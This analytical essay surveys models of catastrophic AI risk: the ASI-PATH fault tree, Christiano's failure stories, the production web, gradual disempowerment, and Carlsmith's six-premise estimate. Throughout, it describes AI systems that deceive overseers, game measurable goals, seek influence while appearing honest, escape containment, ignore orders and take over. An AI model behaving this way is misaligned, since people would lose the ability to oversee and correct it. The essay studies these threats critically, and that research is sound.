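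The dispute about containment concerns deception. In Bostrom's treacherous turn, an AI hides its real goals until it is strong enough to win. Goertzel doubted that an AI less intelligent than humans could keep up the deception, because "maintaining a web of lies rapidly gets very complicated". He expected it to misbehave visibly before it had learned which behaviour people disapprove of or how to hide it. Baum and colleagues named this the "sordid stumble". If Goertzel is right, people will notice a dangerous AI early, when it is easier to contain.

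Bostrom and Goertzel disagreed about how hard it would be for humans to give an AI safe goals. Bostrom argued that a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, is much easier to build in than anything like human values. Goertzel agreed that human values are harder to learn than most concepts but thought the difficulty manageable, given how well machines were learning other complex things.

The two also disagreed about whether an AI might acquire safe goals by itself. Bostrom expected it to protect whatever goals it had. Goertzel suggested that nearly all superintelligent minds might converge on the same values, such as joy, growth and choice, though he conceded that values this abstract could be compatible with systems people would find abhorrent.

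Baum and colleagues chose all the numbers themselves. They estimated the probability that follows from each man's position and how much weight each position deserved.

| Condition | Bostrom's position | Goertzel's position | Weight on Bostrom | Weighted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containment fails | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.51 |
| Humans fail to give the AI safe goals | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.55 |
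| The AI fails to give itself safe goals | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.905 |

Goertzel's position gets the rest of the weight in each row. For containment, this gives (0.1 × 0.6) + (0.9 × 0.5) = 0.51. Baum and colleagues set the probabilities of the other three conditions to 1 for convenience, so the chance of catastrophe came to 0.51 × 0.55 × 0.905, or about 0.25. Equal weights gave 0.26, Bostrom's positions alone gave 0.51, and Goertzel's alone gave 0.1.

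Baum and colleagues warned that these figures were illustrative estimates made with little effort, and that some might be wrong by orders of magnitude. Setting the probabilities of three conditions to 1 also inflated the result. They thought takeoff was probably possible and deterrence unlikely, but the creation of a seed AI was far from certain. If its probability were 0.1, the result would fall from 0.25 to 0.025. Bostrom and Goertzel might also both be wrong, in which case the result could be almost anything.

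The figures 0.25 and 0.26 are close because Baum and colleagues sided mainly with Goertzel on the first two questions and with Bostrom on the third, and the effects nearly cancelled out. The agreement is therefore not evidence that the estimate is robust. Applying the weights to each question separately also assumes that who is right about one question is independent of who is right about the others. Someone who thought that either Bostrom or Goertzel was right about everything, with equal probability, would average 0.51 and 0.1 and get about 0.31.

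Barrett and Baum cautioned that averaging experts' estimates can hide differences in their basic assumptions. Here the separate results are more informative than the average because they show where the two experts disagree. Bostrom's probability is 1.2 times Goertzel's for containment, 2.25 times for human attempts at safe goals and 1.9 times for the AI's own goals. Multiplied together, these ratios give the roughly fivefold gap between their overall results, most of which comes from the two questions about goals.

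The treacherous turn, the best-known of the three disputes, has the least effect on the total. Baum and colleagues gave it a weight of only 0.1, arguing that the AI systems of the time could recognise faces but were nowhere near able to outwit people with lies. If later evidence of deception raised the weight to 0.9, the total would rise only from 0.25 to 0.29. Giving the same weight to Bostrom's view of how difficult it is to build in human values would raise the total to 0.39. The effect of deception is small because Baum and colleagues assumed it would be. They reasoned that containment depends on many other things, such as the speed of takeoff, and so allowed a gap of just 0.1 between the two positions.

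### The trade-off in confinement

Baum and colleagues then asked how strictly people should confine an AI. Bostrom had suggested a single international project whose scientists would live in isolation and communicate with the outside world through one carefully vetted channel. Goertzel criticised this plan and preferred an open project, because he thought contact with many people would make the AI less likely to develop in an undesirable direction.

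Failure of containment and failure to give the AI safe goals are separate conditions on the tree. Strong confinement makes containment less likely to fail, but it may also deprive the AI of the examples and human guidance from which it could learn human values, so that attempts to give it safe goals fail more often. The 2016 diagram had an arrow from confinement to escape but none to the AI's goals. An analyst using only that diagram would conclude that stricter confinement is always safer.

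Suppose strict confinement lowers the weighted probability of a containment failure from 0.51 to 0.41. The overall risk then falls as long as the probability of failing to instil safe goals, now 0.55, stays below about 0.68. Baum and colleagues did not estimate how either probability changes with the strength of confinement, so they could not recommend a level. They suggested that developers might avoid the trade-off by putting a rich record of human decisions and ethical thought inside the confined system. If the system could learn human values from that record without outside contact, strong confinement might be the better choice.

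This modest result would have been hard to get from the two men's essays alone. It replaces a general argument about openness with two quantities that researchers could try to measure, at least in weaker systems.

### How rare such models were

McLean, Read and colleagues (2021), in *The risks associated with Artificial General Intelligence*, looked for peer-reviewed research on the risks from AI with human-level intelligence or above. They searched three databases in August 2020 and found 136 records, including duplicates. Screening these and the reference lists of the eligible articles left 16. Eight were philosophical discussions, two examined existing legal and risk-management arrangements, and one was a survey. The remaining five used modelling, and two of those were the ASI-PATH papers. The other three included a model of the race to build such an AI first. Only the two ASI-PATH papers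 used a fault tree, and only the original one combined measures by society, external restrictions on the AI and safeguards in its design.

The review excluded books, preprints and conference papers, although computer scientists publish much of their work at conferences. It therefore undercounts research on AI risk and may have missed some models. It still shows that little of the journal literature went beyond verbal argument.

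McLean and colleagues, several of whom study safety in transport and other complex systems, also complained that most of the articles dealt with a generic AI without saying what tasks it would perform or where. Most formal risk assessment methods require at least a description of the tasks and goals. ASI-PATH has this weakness too. Without the kind of plans that reactor engineers had for a particular plant, Barrett and Baum had to work from a literature about machines that nobody had designed. They could not inspect such a machine to settle whether a gate should be an AND or an OR.

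### What lies outside the tree

ASI-PATH covers takeover by an AI that has improved itself. Barrett and Baum chose that scope because the scenario had attracted so much attention. Their companion chapter contains a simpler tree with a second route, in which people build an ASI without a seed AI. Both trees require superintelligence and a decisive strategic advantage.

Kaj Sotala, a researcher who had commented on a draft of the 2016 paper, questioned both requirements in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (2018). He pointed out that an AI could be dangerous without being superhuman in every field. It might need only one or two "crucial capabilities", such as skill in biological warfare, cyberwarfare or manipulating people. He also defined a lower threshold than Bostrom's, a *major* strategic advantage, which is enough to pose a catastrophic risk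 to society whether or not the AI ends up in control. He took catastrophic risk to mean serious global damage and at least ten million deaths.

The lower threshold matters most when several AIs exist. An AI with no rivals has good reason to wait until it is sure to win, but one that expects a stronger rival to act first may act immediately, even with a slim chance of success. Sotala imagined a world in which many such AIs turn on people early and do catastrophic damage before anyone contains them. In ASI-PATH, an AI that killed ten million people and was then stopped would count as successfully contained, because it never gained a decisive advantage.

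The tree is even less suited to smaller events. In July 2026, AI agents being tested entered a real company's systems. ASI-PATH has no branch for this incident because the incident required neither runaway self-improvement nor world domination.

An analyst could widen the top event to "an AI system causes serious harm" and put an OR gate below it, with the existing tree as one branch. The new branches would need their own conditions, and some of the existing safeguards would not apply to them. For example, limits on takeoff would not stop an AI that can already cause serious harm.

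## Stories of gradual failure

ASI-PATH ends with one superintelligent AI overpowering everyone else. By 2019, some researchers who worried about AI no longer expected a catastrophe to look like that. The best-known alternative is *What failure looks like* (2019), in which Paul Christiano, then working on AI safety at OpenAI, described a world that uses AI everywhere, grows richer for a while, and loses control of its future over several years.

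### Christiano's two mechanisms

The first mechanism depends on the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob work out whether he should vote for Alice is harder, because no quick test shows whether his choice led to the society he wants. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so it helps mostly with goals that are easy to measure.

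Policing is one of Christiano's examples of how this could go wrong. Officials want a safe city, but they can measure only reported crime and complaints, so they use AI to reduce those. At first the streets do become safer. Then the systems find easier ways to improve the figures, such as hiding police failures and discouraging complaints. Officials notice and correct the measure, and for a while such corrections work. As the systems grow more complicated, people can no longer make the corrections themselves and hand that job to other AI systems, which they again have to judge by something measurable. If companies, investors and legislatures go the same way, human intentions gradually stop determining what happens, an outcome Christiano called "going out with a whimper". There may be no moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

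In the second mechanism, AI systems seek influence for themselves. Developers train AI by trying out a huge number of behaviours and keeping those that score well. A system that seeks influence will also score well, because scoring well gets it deployed. If developers then favour systems that seem honest, seeming honest becomes the best strategy for gaining influence. Once the systems can outthink their human overseers, people have to automate the oversight, and the automated overseers may also seek influence.

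In the scenario Christiano called "going out with a bang", an influence-seeking AI system does best by being useful while people can still recover from a mass failure of AI. It loses that incentive once society is too dependent on AI to recover. A war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack then makes a few systems misbehave, their failures push others into situations unlike anything in their training, and the disruption spreads. Afterwards people cannot get rid of the remaining systems. Christiano also imagined a quiet version, in which military leaders issue an order one day and find it ignored.

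Christiano admitted that he did not know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. Developers improve AI in small steps, so they might obtain a system that does roughly what they want before any system is clever enough to benefit from seeking influence. But many different goals make influence useful, while few match the intended one. Garfinkel criticised this kind of counting argument with his example of aeroplane windows. Christiano's stronger argument is that, in a sophisticated system that doesn't yet fully grasp the intended goal, a little more influence-seeking may raise the training score as much as a slightly better grasp of the goal would.

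*Distilling the Discussion* (2020), a summary of the debate that followed the post, clarifies that the systems in the post's first part are not narrow and do have agency. Some readers had taken them for simple tools.

### Doing without the leap

In Bostrom's scenario, a machine can take control only if it is far ahead of its nearest rival. In Christiano's story, the gap that matters is between AI systems and people. Many systems of similar ability can widen that gap together, so none of them needs a sudden jump in capability. The "bang" is still abrupt, but it comes after people have grown more dependent on AI for years.

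Without the leap, people have years to fix the fault, so the argument needs a reason why they don't. Christiano answered that states which slow down fall behind economically and militarily, and that precautions may be expensive while the size of the danger remains unclear. He added that a society which deals well with small failures may never see a medium-sized one, and so may never be frightened into a larger response. This last answer weakens the hope Garfinkel had raised that gradual progress will bring useful warnings, but it is still a conjecture, since small failures could equally teach people what causes the large ones.

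Christiano did not rule out fast progress, which he thought would make everything worse. If it were fast enough, the same two problems would occur inside one AI laboratory instead of across the world. In a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, he discussed factors that increase the risk and said that almost any of them could be dropped and some risk would remain. This makes his argument harder to refute, but also harder to test. In ASI-PATH, by contrast, preventing any one of the six conditions prevents the catastrophe.

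### Had the argument changed?

In 2019, Tom Adamczewski, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, examined which assumptions had been abandoned since Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. The book combined the problem of giving AI the right goals, known as alignment, with the assumption of a discontinuous jump in capability, and concluded that catastrophe was likely. Adamczewski argued that the decisive strategic advantage, the treacherous turn and the claim that people could not learn about alignment by trial and error depended on this jump.

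Christiano and the researcher Katja Grace still argued from the alignment problem, but without assuming a sudden jump in AI capabilities. Other writers also set aside the alignment problem and worried about deliberate misuse, war between great powers, or competition that erodes human values. Adamczewski found that the newer arguments were generally less detailed than the old one, and that the risks unrelated to alignment were rarely existential.

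In *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019), Richard Ngo counted at least six arguments that a person could accept or reject separately. One is the classic case about machines that maximise a goal, another is Christiano's economic argument, and a third is that no human is safe enough to be trusted with absolute power. The most general is that anything with effects as large as AI's deserves attention.

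Ngo thought the variety of arguments was weak evidence against their quality. When a field's conclusion stays the same while its reasons change, its members may be looking for reasons to keep believing it. But he noted that someone in the 1930s could have feared nuclear weapons because of deliberate use, accidents, an unexpectedly large chain reaction or political instability, and the general concern would have been justified even though some of the reasons were not. He asked researchers to describe more concretely how people would deploy AI and what would then go wrong.

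The philosopher Joe Carlsmith replied that the core of the argument had not changed. He is right at a high level, since in both Bostrom's version and Christiano's, people build systems more capable than themselves without knowing how to give them the right goals. But ten years of smooth progress would be strong evidence against a story that needs a sudden jump, and almost none against Christiano's. Anyone who treats the two as one argument could keep switching from the weaker version to the stronger without noticing that a prediction had failed.

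### Failures with nobody to blame

In 2021, Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, published a scenario called the "production web", in which no AI need be deceptive and no single company is at fault. He and Stuart Russell retold it in *TASRA* (2023). In their version, companies buy software that helps managers make profitable decisions, and managers find that it can do almost their whole job. Companies that automate fully can act and negotiate faster, and they prefer to trade with others that are equally fast, so companies that keep human staff lose business. Automated firms in mining, construction, freight and manufacturing eventually supply one another with everything they need.

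Living standards rise for years, and many of the people who lose their jobs receive generous payments. But once the firms can trade entirely among themselves, they no longer need people as workers or customers. They begin to use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and by then people depend on the firms too much to shut them down easily. Even in the best ending, the economy is disrupted for decades.

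The scenario assumes that owners and governments in many countries cannot agree in time on when to stop, and that the automated firms could keep operating when shareholders, courts and armies object. Critch and Russell compare these firms to the oil industry, which people built and now find hard to regulate. The comparison makes resistance to regulation plausible, but oil companies have never operated without human customers.

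*TASRA* sorts all large-scale harms from AI with a decision tree based on accountability. If no single identifiable group is responsible for the technology, the harm is Type 1, "diffusion of responsibility", which includes the production web. Otherwise, the type depends on what the group's members expected and intended.

| Answer | Type of harm |
|---|---|
| They expected no major impact | 2. Bigger than expected |
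| They expected a major impact but no substantial risk | 3. Worse than expected |
| They foresaw harm but did not intend it | 4. Willful indifference |
| They intended harm and are not a state | 5. Criminal weaponization |
| They intended harm and are a state | 6. State weaponization |

Critch and Russell liken this to fault tree analysis because the branches leave no case out. It is closer to a taxonomy, since it has no AND gates and nothing to calculate. They also warn that completeness alone is of little use, because one could divide all harms by whether they occur on a prime-numbered day of the month. Their own question is more useful because it helps identify which party to regulate. In the production web there may be no such party, which is a reason to look for rules that cover the interactions between firms.

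In November 2022, DeepMind researchers reviewed published threat models, or accounts of how AI could cause a catastrophe, and classified them more technically, by what makes a system's goals go wrong and how this leads to catastrophe. Either the system exploits flaws in the feedback that developers give it, or the feedback is correct but the system still learns a goal that leads it astray in new situations. Catastrophe then comes through systems that seek power or through the interaction of many systems. In this classification, Christiano's whimper starts with flawed feedback and proceeds through interaction, while his bang requires power-seeking. Engineers need to know why a system's goals went wrong, because better feedback would do little for a system that learned the wrong goal from correct feedback.

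### Erosion and its critics

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) named the two families of scenario "decisive" and "accumulative". Under the decisive hypothesis, an abrupt, large-scale event causes extinction or permanent decline. Under the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society's resilience until some trigger causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. These disruptions are familiar problems, such as manipulation, surveillance, cyberattacks and lost jobs. If she is right, the people who work on these problems and those who work on human extinction are partly studying the same thing. The accumulative hypothesis depends on critical thresholds, but Kasirzadeh leaves their values to other work, so it does not yet show how close any society is to one.

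In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the fullest account of slow decline. They argue that economies, cultures and states now serve human interests partly because people control them deliberately, such as by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need people. A government that relies on its citizens to pay taxes and serve in the army has a reason to keep them reasonably content, whether or not it holds elections. If AI does the work, that reason disappears, even if every AI system does what its owner wants. Losing influence in one area also causes losses in others. Companies that no longer need workers can spend their profits to influence laws and public opinion, and the new laws may speed up automation.

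In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the paper and said he knew of no good solution to the problem, but pointed out that AI could cause a disaster earlier and faster in other ways. The probability of gradual disempowerment therefore depends partly on how likely people are to survive those disasters.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, criticises the mechanism itself. He objects that in both Kasirzadeh's and Kulveit's accounts, every feedback makes matters worse and society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. Historically, people have argued over new technologies, organised against them and sometimes changed their course. He borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, in which technology opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it. People may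 also react before the technology is ready. Customers who believe that a bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money, and the mere expectation of powerful AI could similarly cause political upheaval.

Jedlička's complaint about what the scenarios leave out is fair, but it doesn't show that opposition would be strong enough to prevent the failures they describe. Christiano and Critch had both imagined people who resist and then lose to competitors who don't. The disagreement depends on whether rivals can agree to slow down together. If they can, the disadvantage of acting alone no longer matters much.

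Another difficulty is deciding what counts as disempowerment. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes how much influence people have at a given time, on a scale from 0 to 1, from the probability that they keep or regain meaningful influence in the long run. A society that had handed over most decisions but could still take them back could score low on the first measure and high on the second, so dependence alone is not the catastrophe.

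### Why a tree cannot draw a loop

A feedback loop exists when a system's output becomes part of its input. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out that such loops can either amplify or dampen the system's behaviour. In the stories above, automation weakens human oversight, which makes further automation easier.

Several papers from 2026 describe how gradual failure might happen at work. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a tired supervisor approves any plan that reads well. Developers treat the approvals as evidence of success and train the system on them, so it learns to write plans that are easy to approve, and supervision gets worse. *Agency and Architectural Limits* adds an employer who sees work going smoothly and raises quotas, leaving less time for each check. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* describes a slower loop in which firms automate the junior jobs where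 future experts would have learned enough to check the AI.

In gradual failure, automation can be both a cause and an effect of weak oversight. A fault tree cannot show this loop because it places causes below their effects. Modellers who want a simple diagram tend to leave out the loop. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) labels gradual loss of control "non-linear", yet its flowchart runs in sequence from AI capability to widespread use, lost jobs and people who cannot afford to live. Such a sequence can show where a safeguard might go, but not whether the process speeds up or dies away.

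A modeller can keep the loop by drawing each month separately, so that this month's oversight affects next month's automation. An event tree with one yes-or-no question a month then has 4,096 branches after a year. A Bayesian network is more compact, but the modeller still has to supply the strength of each link, and the outcome depends on those strengths. As in Yudkowsky's chain reaction, the loop dies away if each round of automation leads to a sufficiently smaller one. If the rounds don't shrink, a company ends up automating everything. Public opposition of the kind Jedlička describes could stop a runaway loop by shrinking each round enough.

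### Equations for a loop

Some researchers have written such loops as differential equations, which give the rate at which each quantity changes. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) proves that its model of skill and delegation has two regions that lead to different long-run outcomes, and that assistance can bring short-term gains and long-term losses. Park, Kim and Han study a similar loop in *The enrichment paradox* (2026). Their model has only two equations, so it is a good one to work through.

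Let *H* be human skill, *D* the share of tasks that people delegate to AI, and *K* the AI's ability, all between 0 and 1. Then

rate of change of *H* = α(*H* + ε)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − β*HD*

rate of change of *D* = *D*(1 − *D*)[γ(*K* − *H*) + δ*D*].

In the first equation, people learn at a rate α from the tasks they still do themselves and forget at a rate β as they delegate. Learning builds on existing skill, so the equation includes a small constant ε, set at 0.01, that lets a complete beginner start learning. In the second equation, people delegate more when the AI is better than they are and less when it is worse. The parameter γ sets how strongly they respond to this difference, and δ sets how strongly they copy one another. More delegation means less practice, so skill falls, the AI's advantage grows, and people delegate still more.

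A simplified case of the loop shows that a moderate difference in the AI's ability can push people's skill to opposite extremes. The case leaves out copying and ε, and people learn and forget at equal rates. They start with a skill of 0.8 and delegate 20% of tasks, which is slightly too much to maintain their skill. If the AI's ability is 0.7, people are better than it is and start taking tasks back. Once they delegate less than about 17%, their skill begins to recover, and it eventually returns to 1. If the AI's ability is 0.9, they delegate more, and their skill eventually falls to zero.

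Park and colleagues also simulated a population of individuals with some random variation. Average skill stayed above 0.80 while the AI's ability was below 0.80, then dropped to 0.59 at an ability of 0.85 and to 0.16 at 0.90. The "paradox" is that a better tool leaves people worse at the task. The simulation also allowed a comparison of remedies, which none of the stories allowed. Requiring people to do 20% of tasks without AI preserved 92% more skill than the baseline simulation, and periodic AI failures also helped because they forced people to practise.

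The numbers deserve much less confidence than the mechanism. Park and colleagues fitted one forgetting rate to one observed decline each for students, doctors, navigators and pilots, and any model with an adjustable rate could fit a single decline. Their larger test used school mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, with internet adoption as a proxy for delegation. Because they took adoption from the records instead of predicting it, the test examined whether skill falls as technology spreads. It did not examine whether falling skill leads people to delegate more, which is the link that completes the feedback loop.

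The paper's claim that the collapse is nearly irreversible is also doubtful. The paper estimates that recovery from zero skill takes about 1/(αε), or 100/α. But if people stop delegating entirely, the first equation takes them from zero to half of full skill in only 4.6/α, because learning speeds up as skill returns, and from half to 95% in another 2.9/α. The second equation traps people in the model. Once they have delegated everything, they continue to do so even if the AI's ability falls to zero, because they copy each other, whereas real people would presumably notice that the AI had stopped working.

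The critical ability of about 0.85 comes from the simulation and ranges from 0.82 to 0.92 depending on the assumptions. Park and colleagues estimated real AI systems' ability from four tests, including medical and bar exams, and found that GPT-4 had passed the threshold by March 2023. A bar exam is a poor measure of how much of a lawyer's work an AI can do, so this is weak evidence that any profession has reached the threshold.

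The model also covers only skill. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes the economy, politics and culture as a coupled system in which damage to one destabilises the others. A model of that system would need at least three variables and six links, one in each direction for every pair. Accounting for Jedlička's objection would require another variable for how strongly people react when they notice that they are losing influence, which would be at least as hard to estimate as the forgetting rates.

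## Carlsmith's six premises and their probabilities

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) breaks the case for worrying about AI into six premises, estimates a probability for each and multiplies them. This argument is much broader than the narrow process for which the loop equations gave precise results, and its mathematics is much simpler. Carlsmith, who worked at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risk, cared less about the final figure than about giving people who disagreed something specific to argue over.

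### The premises and the product

Carlsmith's argument concerns AI systems that are advanced, planning and strategically aware, which he calls APS systems. Advanced systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. Planning systems make plans in pursuit of objectives, and strategically aware systems understand reasonably well what they would gain from having power over people. APS systems don't have to be superhuman at everything or improve themselves, so the argument covers cases that ASI-PATH leaves out.

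| Premise, by 2070 | Probability if the earlier premises are true | Probability of all premises so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. APS systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
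| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

By an existential catastrophe, he means roughly an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to human civilisation.

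Each probability assumes that all the earlier premises are true. Carlsmith's 65% for the fourth premise therefore applies only if companies can build APS systems, have strong reasons to do so, and find safe ones much harder to make than dangerous ones that look good enough to use. By his figures, the chance that the first four premises are all true is about 14%. A reader who enters 14%, the overall chance of a trillion-dollar failure by 2070, as the fourth probability counts the first three premises twice, which lowers the total from 5% to about 1%.

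The two 40% figures lower the total most. On the third premise, Carlsmith thought it would be very hard to remove every tendency to seek power, but a developer needs only a system that behaves well in the situations it will meet. He also expected ordinary testing to expose many problems unless a system actively deceived its testers, which he considered possible but fairly specific behaviour. On the fifth, he pointed out that a trillion dollars in damage is about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is very far from humans losing control everywhere. People might respond to such a disaster with product recalls, new laws or bans.

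In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The revised report still gives his original probabilities for the premises, so it does not show which ones he changed. A reader who now considers the first two premises certain, and keeps the other four probabilities, gets an overall estimate of about 10%.

### Where the reviewers disagreed

Open Philanthropy asked other researchers to review the report, and Carlsmith collected twelve of the reviews in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021). *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, a 2023 reconstruction of the argument, puts the reviewers' median estimate at 9.15%. A few reviewers did not give every probability because they did not accept the division into six premises. The philosopher David Thorstad's figures multiply to 0.00002%, while Nate Soares gave more than 77%.

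Another set of estimates came from 21 superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting competitions. Carlsmith published their results in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023). The table compares his original figures with those of Thorstad, the philosopher Christian Tarsney and the median superforecaster.

| Premise | Original | Tarsney | Thorstad | Superforecasters |
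|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasible | 65% | 55% | 75% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 80% | 20% | 90% |
| 3. Safe systems much harder | 40% | 50% | 0.1% | 58% |
| 4. Trillion-dollar damage | 65% | 40% | 30% | 25% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 50% | 0.5% | 5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 80% | 98% | 40% |
| Product | 5% | 3.5% | 0.00002% | 0.2% |

Tarsney's overall probability is close to Carlsmith's, even though he disagreed on five of the six premises. Thorstad disagreed mostly about the third and fifth. The superforecasters gave the first three premises a combined probability of 42%, twice Carlsmith's figure, but gave the last three only 0.5%, compared with his 25%. They were more inclined than Carlsmith to expect dangerous systems and far more confident that people would contain them, which the overall probabilities alone would not show.

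The sixth premise is partly ethical, since it depends on how bad a future run by AI systems would be. Carlsmith gave this as one reason not to defer to the superforecasters, but their disagreement on this premise explains little of the gap between their overall estimates. Replacing the superforecasters' 40% with his 95% would raise the product of their six probabilities only from 0.2% to 0.5%.

Carlsmith moved only somewhat towards the forecasters' view. Their written arguments had mostly failed to persuade him, and he was unsure how much weight to give a good record on short-term questions when the events being forecast were decades away. In the original report he had also admitted a bias of his own, because most of the people he discussed the subject with were heavily selected for being worried about it.

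### Do many stages push the answer down?

Eliezer Yudkowsky has warned of a "multiple stage fallacy", in which someone makes an event look improbable by dividing it into many stages and giving each a cautious probability. People hesitate to call anything nearly certain, so each extra premise tends to lower the overall probability. If every premise gets 80%, the result is 26% with six premises and 11% with ten.

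People may also fail to imagine that the earlier premises have come true. Participants in a workshop on the 2023 reconstruction had this difficulty with the fourth premise. Even if safe systems are much harder to build, a careful developer may have built some and be using them for defence. Or every system may be dangerous, or one may improve too fast for anyone to respond. To estimate the probability of the fourth premise, people have to average over all these possibilities, weighting each by how likely it is given the first three premises, and few can do that in their heads.

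Carlsmith agreed that both biases were possible, but he replied in the discussion of the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* that leaving a claim undivided can hide how many conditions it contains. He also checked his estimate by restating the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This check is weak because he was already used to thinking in six premises and deliberately kept his figures consistent. The number of stages is somewhat arbitrary. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) uses four: capable systems, misaligned goals, power-seeking and existential consequences.

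The superforecasters' overall probability that all six premises are true was 1%, five times the product of their medians. This looks like better evidence of the bias, but medians can produce such a gap even when nobody has made a mistake. Suppose three forecasters consider two premises. One gives 10% and 90%, another gives 90% and 10%, and the third gives 10% to both. Their products are 9%, 9% and 1%, so the median product is 9%. But the median for each premise is 10%, and multiplying those medians gives 1%. Testing for the bias would require comparing each forecaster's direct estimate with the product of that person's six answers.

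The superforecasters also answered a question with fewer stages. They gave a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2070 and, if it arrives by then, a 6% chance that it escapes control and causes an existential catastrophe by 2200. Multiplying these gives 2.4%, which is higher than 1% but covers another 130 years, so the difference may have nothing to do with the number of stages.

### Other routes to catastrophe

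The product is also too low because a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises is false. Someone might build an APS system out of scientific curiosity without a strong incentive, or a system might seek power without meeting the definition of an APS system. Carlsmith therefore called his estimate a lower bound for catastrophes from power-seeking AI, and thought adding a percentage point or two would cover these other routes. He left out deliberate misuse by people and failures that involve no power-seeking, such as Christiano's "whimper".

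The fourth premise also excludes some takeovers. Participants in the workshop on the 2023 reconstruction imagined people handing more and more authority to a system that gains its resources entirely legally. Such a system could end up in control without first causing a trillion dollars of damage.

Kaj Sotala had organised a chapter around this problem, "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk" (2018). A disjunctive model joins several routes to the harm with an OR gate, so any one of them is enough. In Sotala's model, an AI might become dangerous through rapid self-improvement, through one or two crucial capabilities, or because people gradually give it more power. It might then escape human control, or its owners might release it to make money or to keep up with a competitor. Better confinement would prevent an escape but not a release by the owners.

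Several improbable routes can add up to a substantial risk. If there are five independent routes, each with a 3% chance of leading to catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.97⁵ ≈ 0.14, or 14%.

The 14% depends heavily on the routes being independent. If all five depend on the same underlying failure, so that either all lead to catastrophe or none does, the total is still 3%. Lists of routes also have the opposite bias to chains of premises, because splitting a route in two tends to raise the total, as it did with the nodes in ASI-PATH. Sotala's chapter gives good reason to check which routes a chain of premises leaves out, but it doesn't give probabilities for them.

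Soares also reversed the argument. He reasoned that survival requires several things to go right, because many groups are trying to build very powerful AI and any one of them could cause a catastrophe. Eli Lifland, another reviewer, thought the report should have examined how people could reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely, rather than how they might avoid one. Carlsmith's and Soares's versions are logically equivalent, since the probabilities of catastrophe and survival add up to one. But they encourage different defaults, because doubting each item lowers the estimated risk with Carlsmith's list and raises it with Soares's. Soares's version may also demand too much, since people have survived earlier dangers by improvising, without meeting any fixed list of conditions.

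### Putting a spread around each number

Carlsmith's estimates were more uncertain than a single figure can show. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate also moved between 1% and 10%, partly depending on his mood.

The 2023 reconstruction replaces each figure with a probability distribution. For each premise, it converts the reviewers' estimates into log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and fits a bell curve to them. Log-odds can take any value, so any value drawn from the curve converts back to a probability between 0 and 1. A computer then draws one probability for each premise, multiplies the six, and repeats this many times. In one set of results, half of the products were below 1% and a tenth were above 15%.

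A writer using the name Froolow had earlier added uncertainty to the six premises in a similar way and found that the estimated risk fell. In the reconstruction, the median total risk also falls, from 5% to about 0.75%, as the spread around the original figures widens. The mean barely changes, so the lower median does not mean that uncertainty itself reduces the risk.

An example with two premises shows why. If each has a probability of 40%, the product is 16%. Now suppose each probability is equally likely to be 10% or 70%, which still averages 40%. The four possible products are 1%, 7%, 7% and 49%. Their median is 7%, but their mean is still 16%. Someone who considers these four products equally likely should base decisions on the mean, a 16% chance of catastrophe, so the lower median is no reason to be less concerned.

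If the argument is reversed, the same ignorance makes the world look more dangerous. When *survival* requires two things to go right, each with the same spread, the median chance of survival falls from 16% to 7%, so the median chance of catastrophe rises from 84% to 93%.

The mean stays the same only if the premises' uncertainties are independent. In general, for two uncertain probabilities *x* and *y*,

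E[*xy*] = E[*x*] E[*y*] + cov(*x*, *y*),

where E is the mean and cov, the covariance, is positive if *x* and *y* tend to be high together. If both probabilities in the example are 10% or both are 70%, the product is 1% or 49%, with a mean of 25% instead of 16%. This matters for AI because evidence that alignment is difficult would probably raise several premises at once. The reconstruction leaves covariance out, so its mean may be too low.

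Leaving it out also misrepresents what experts think. Half of the simulated totals were below 1%, although the reviewers' median was 9.15%. This is probably because the simulation draws a value for each premise separately, and so combines opinions that no single reviewer holds. One value as low as Thorstad's 0.1% keeps the whole product at or below 0.1%, however high the other five values are.

### Belief and plausibility

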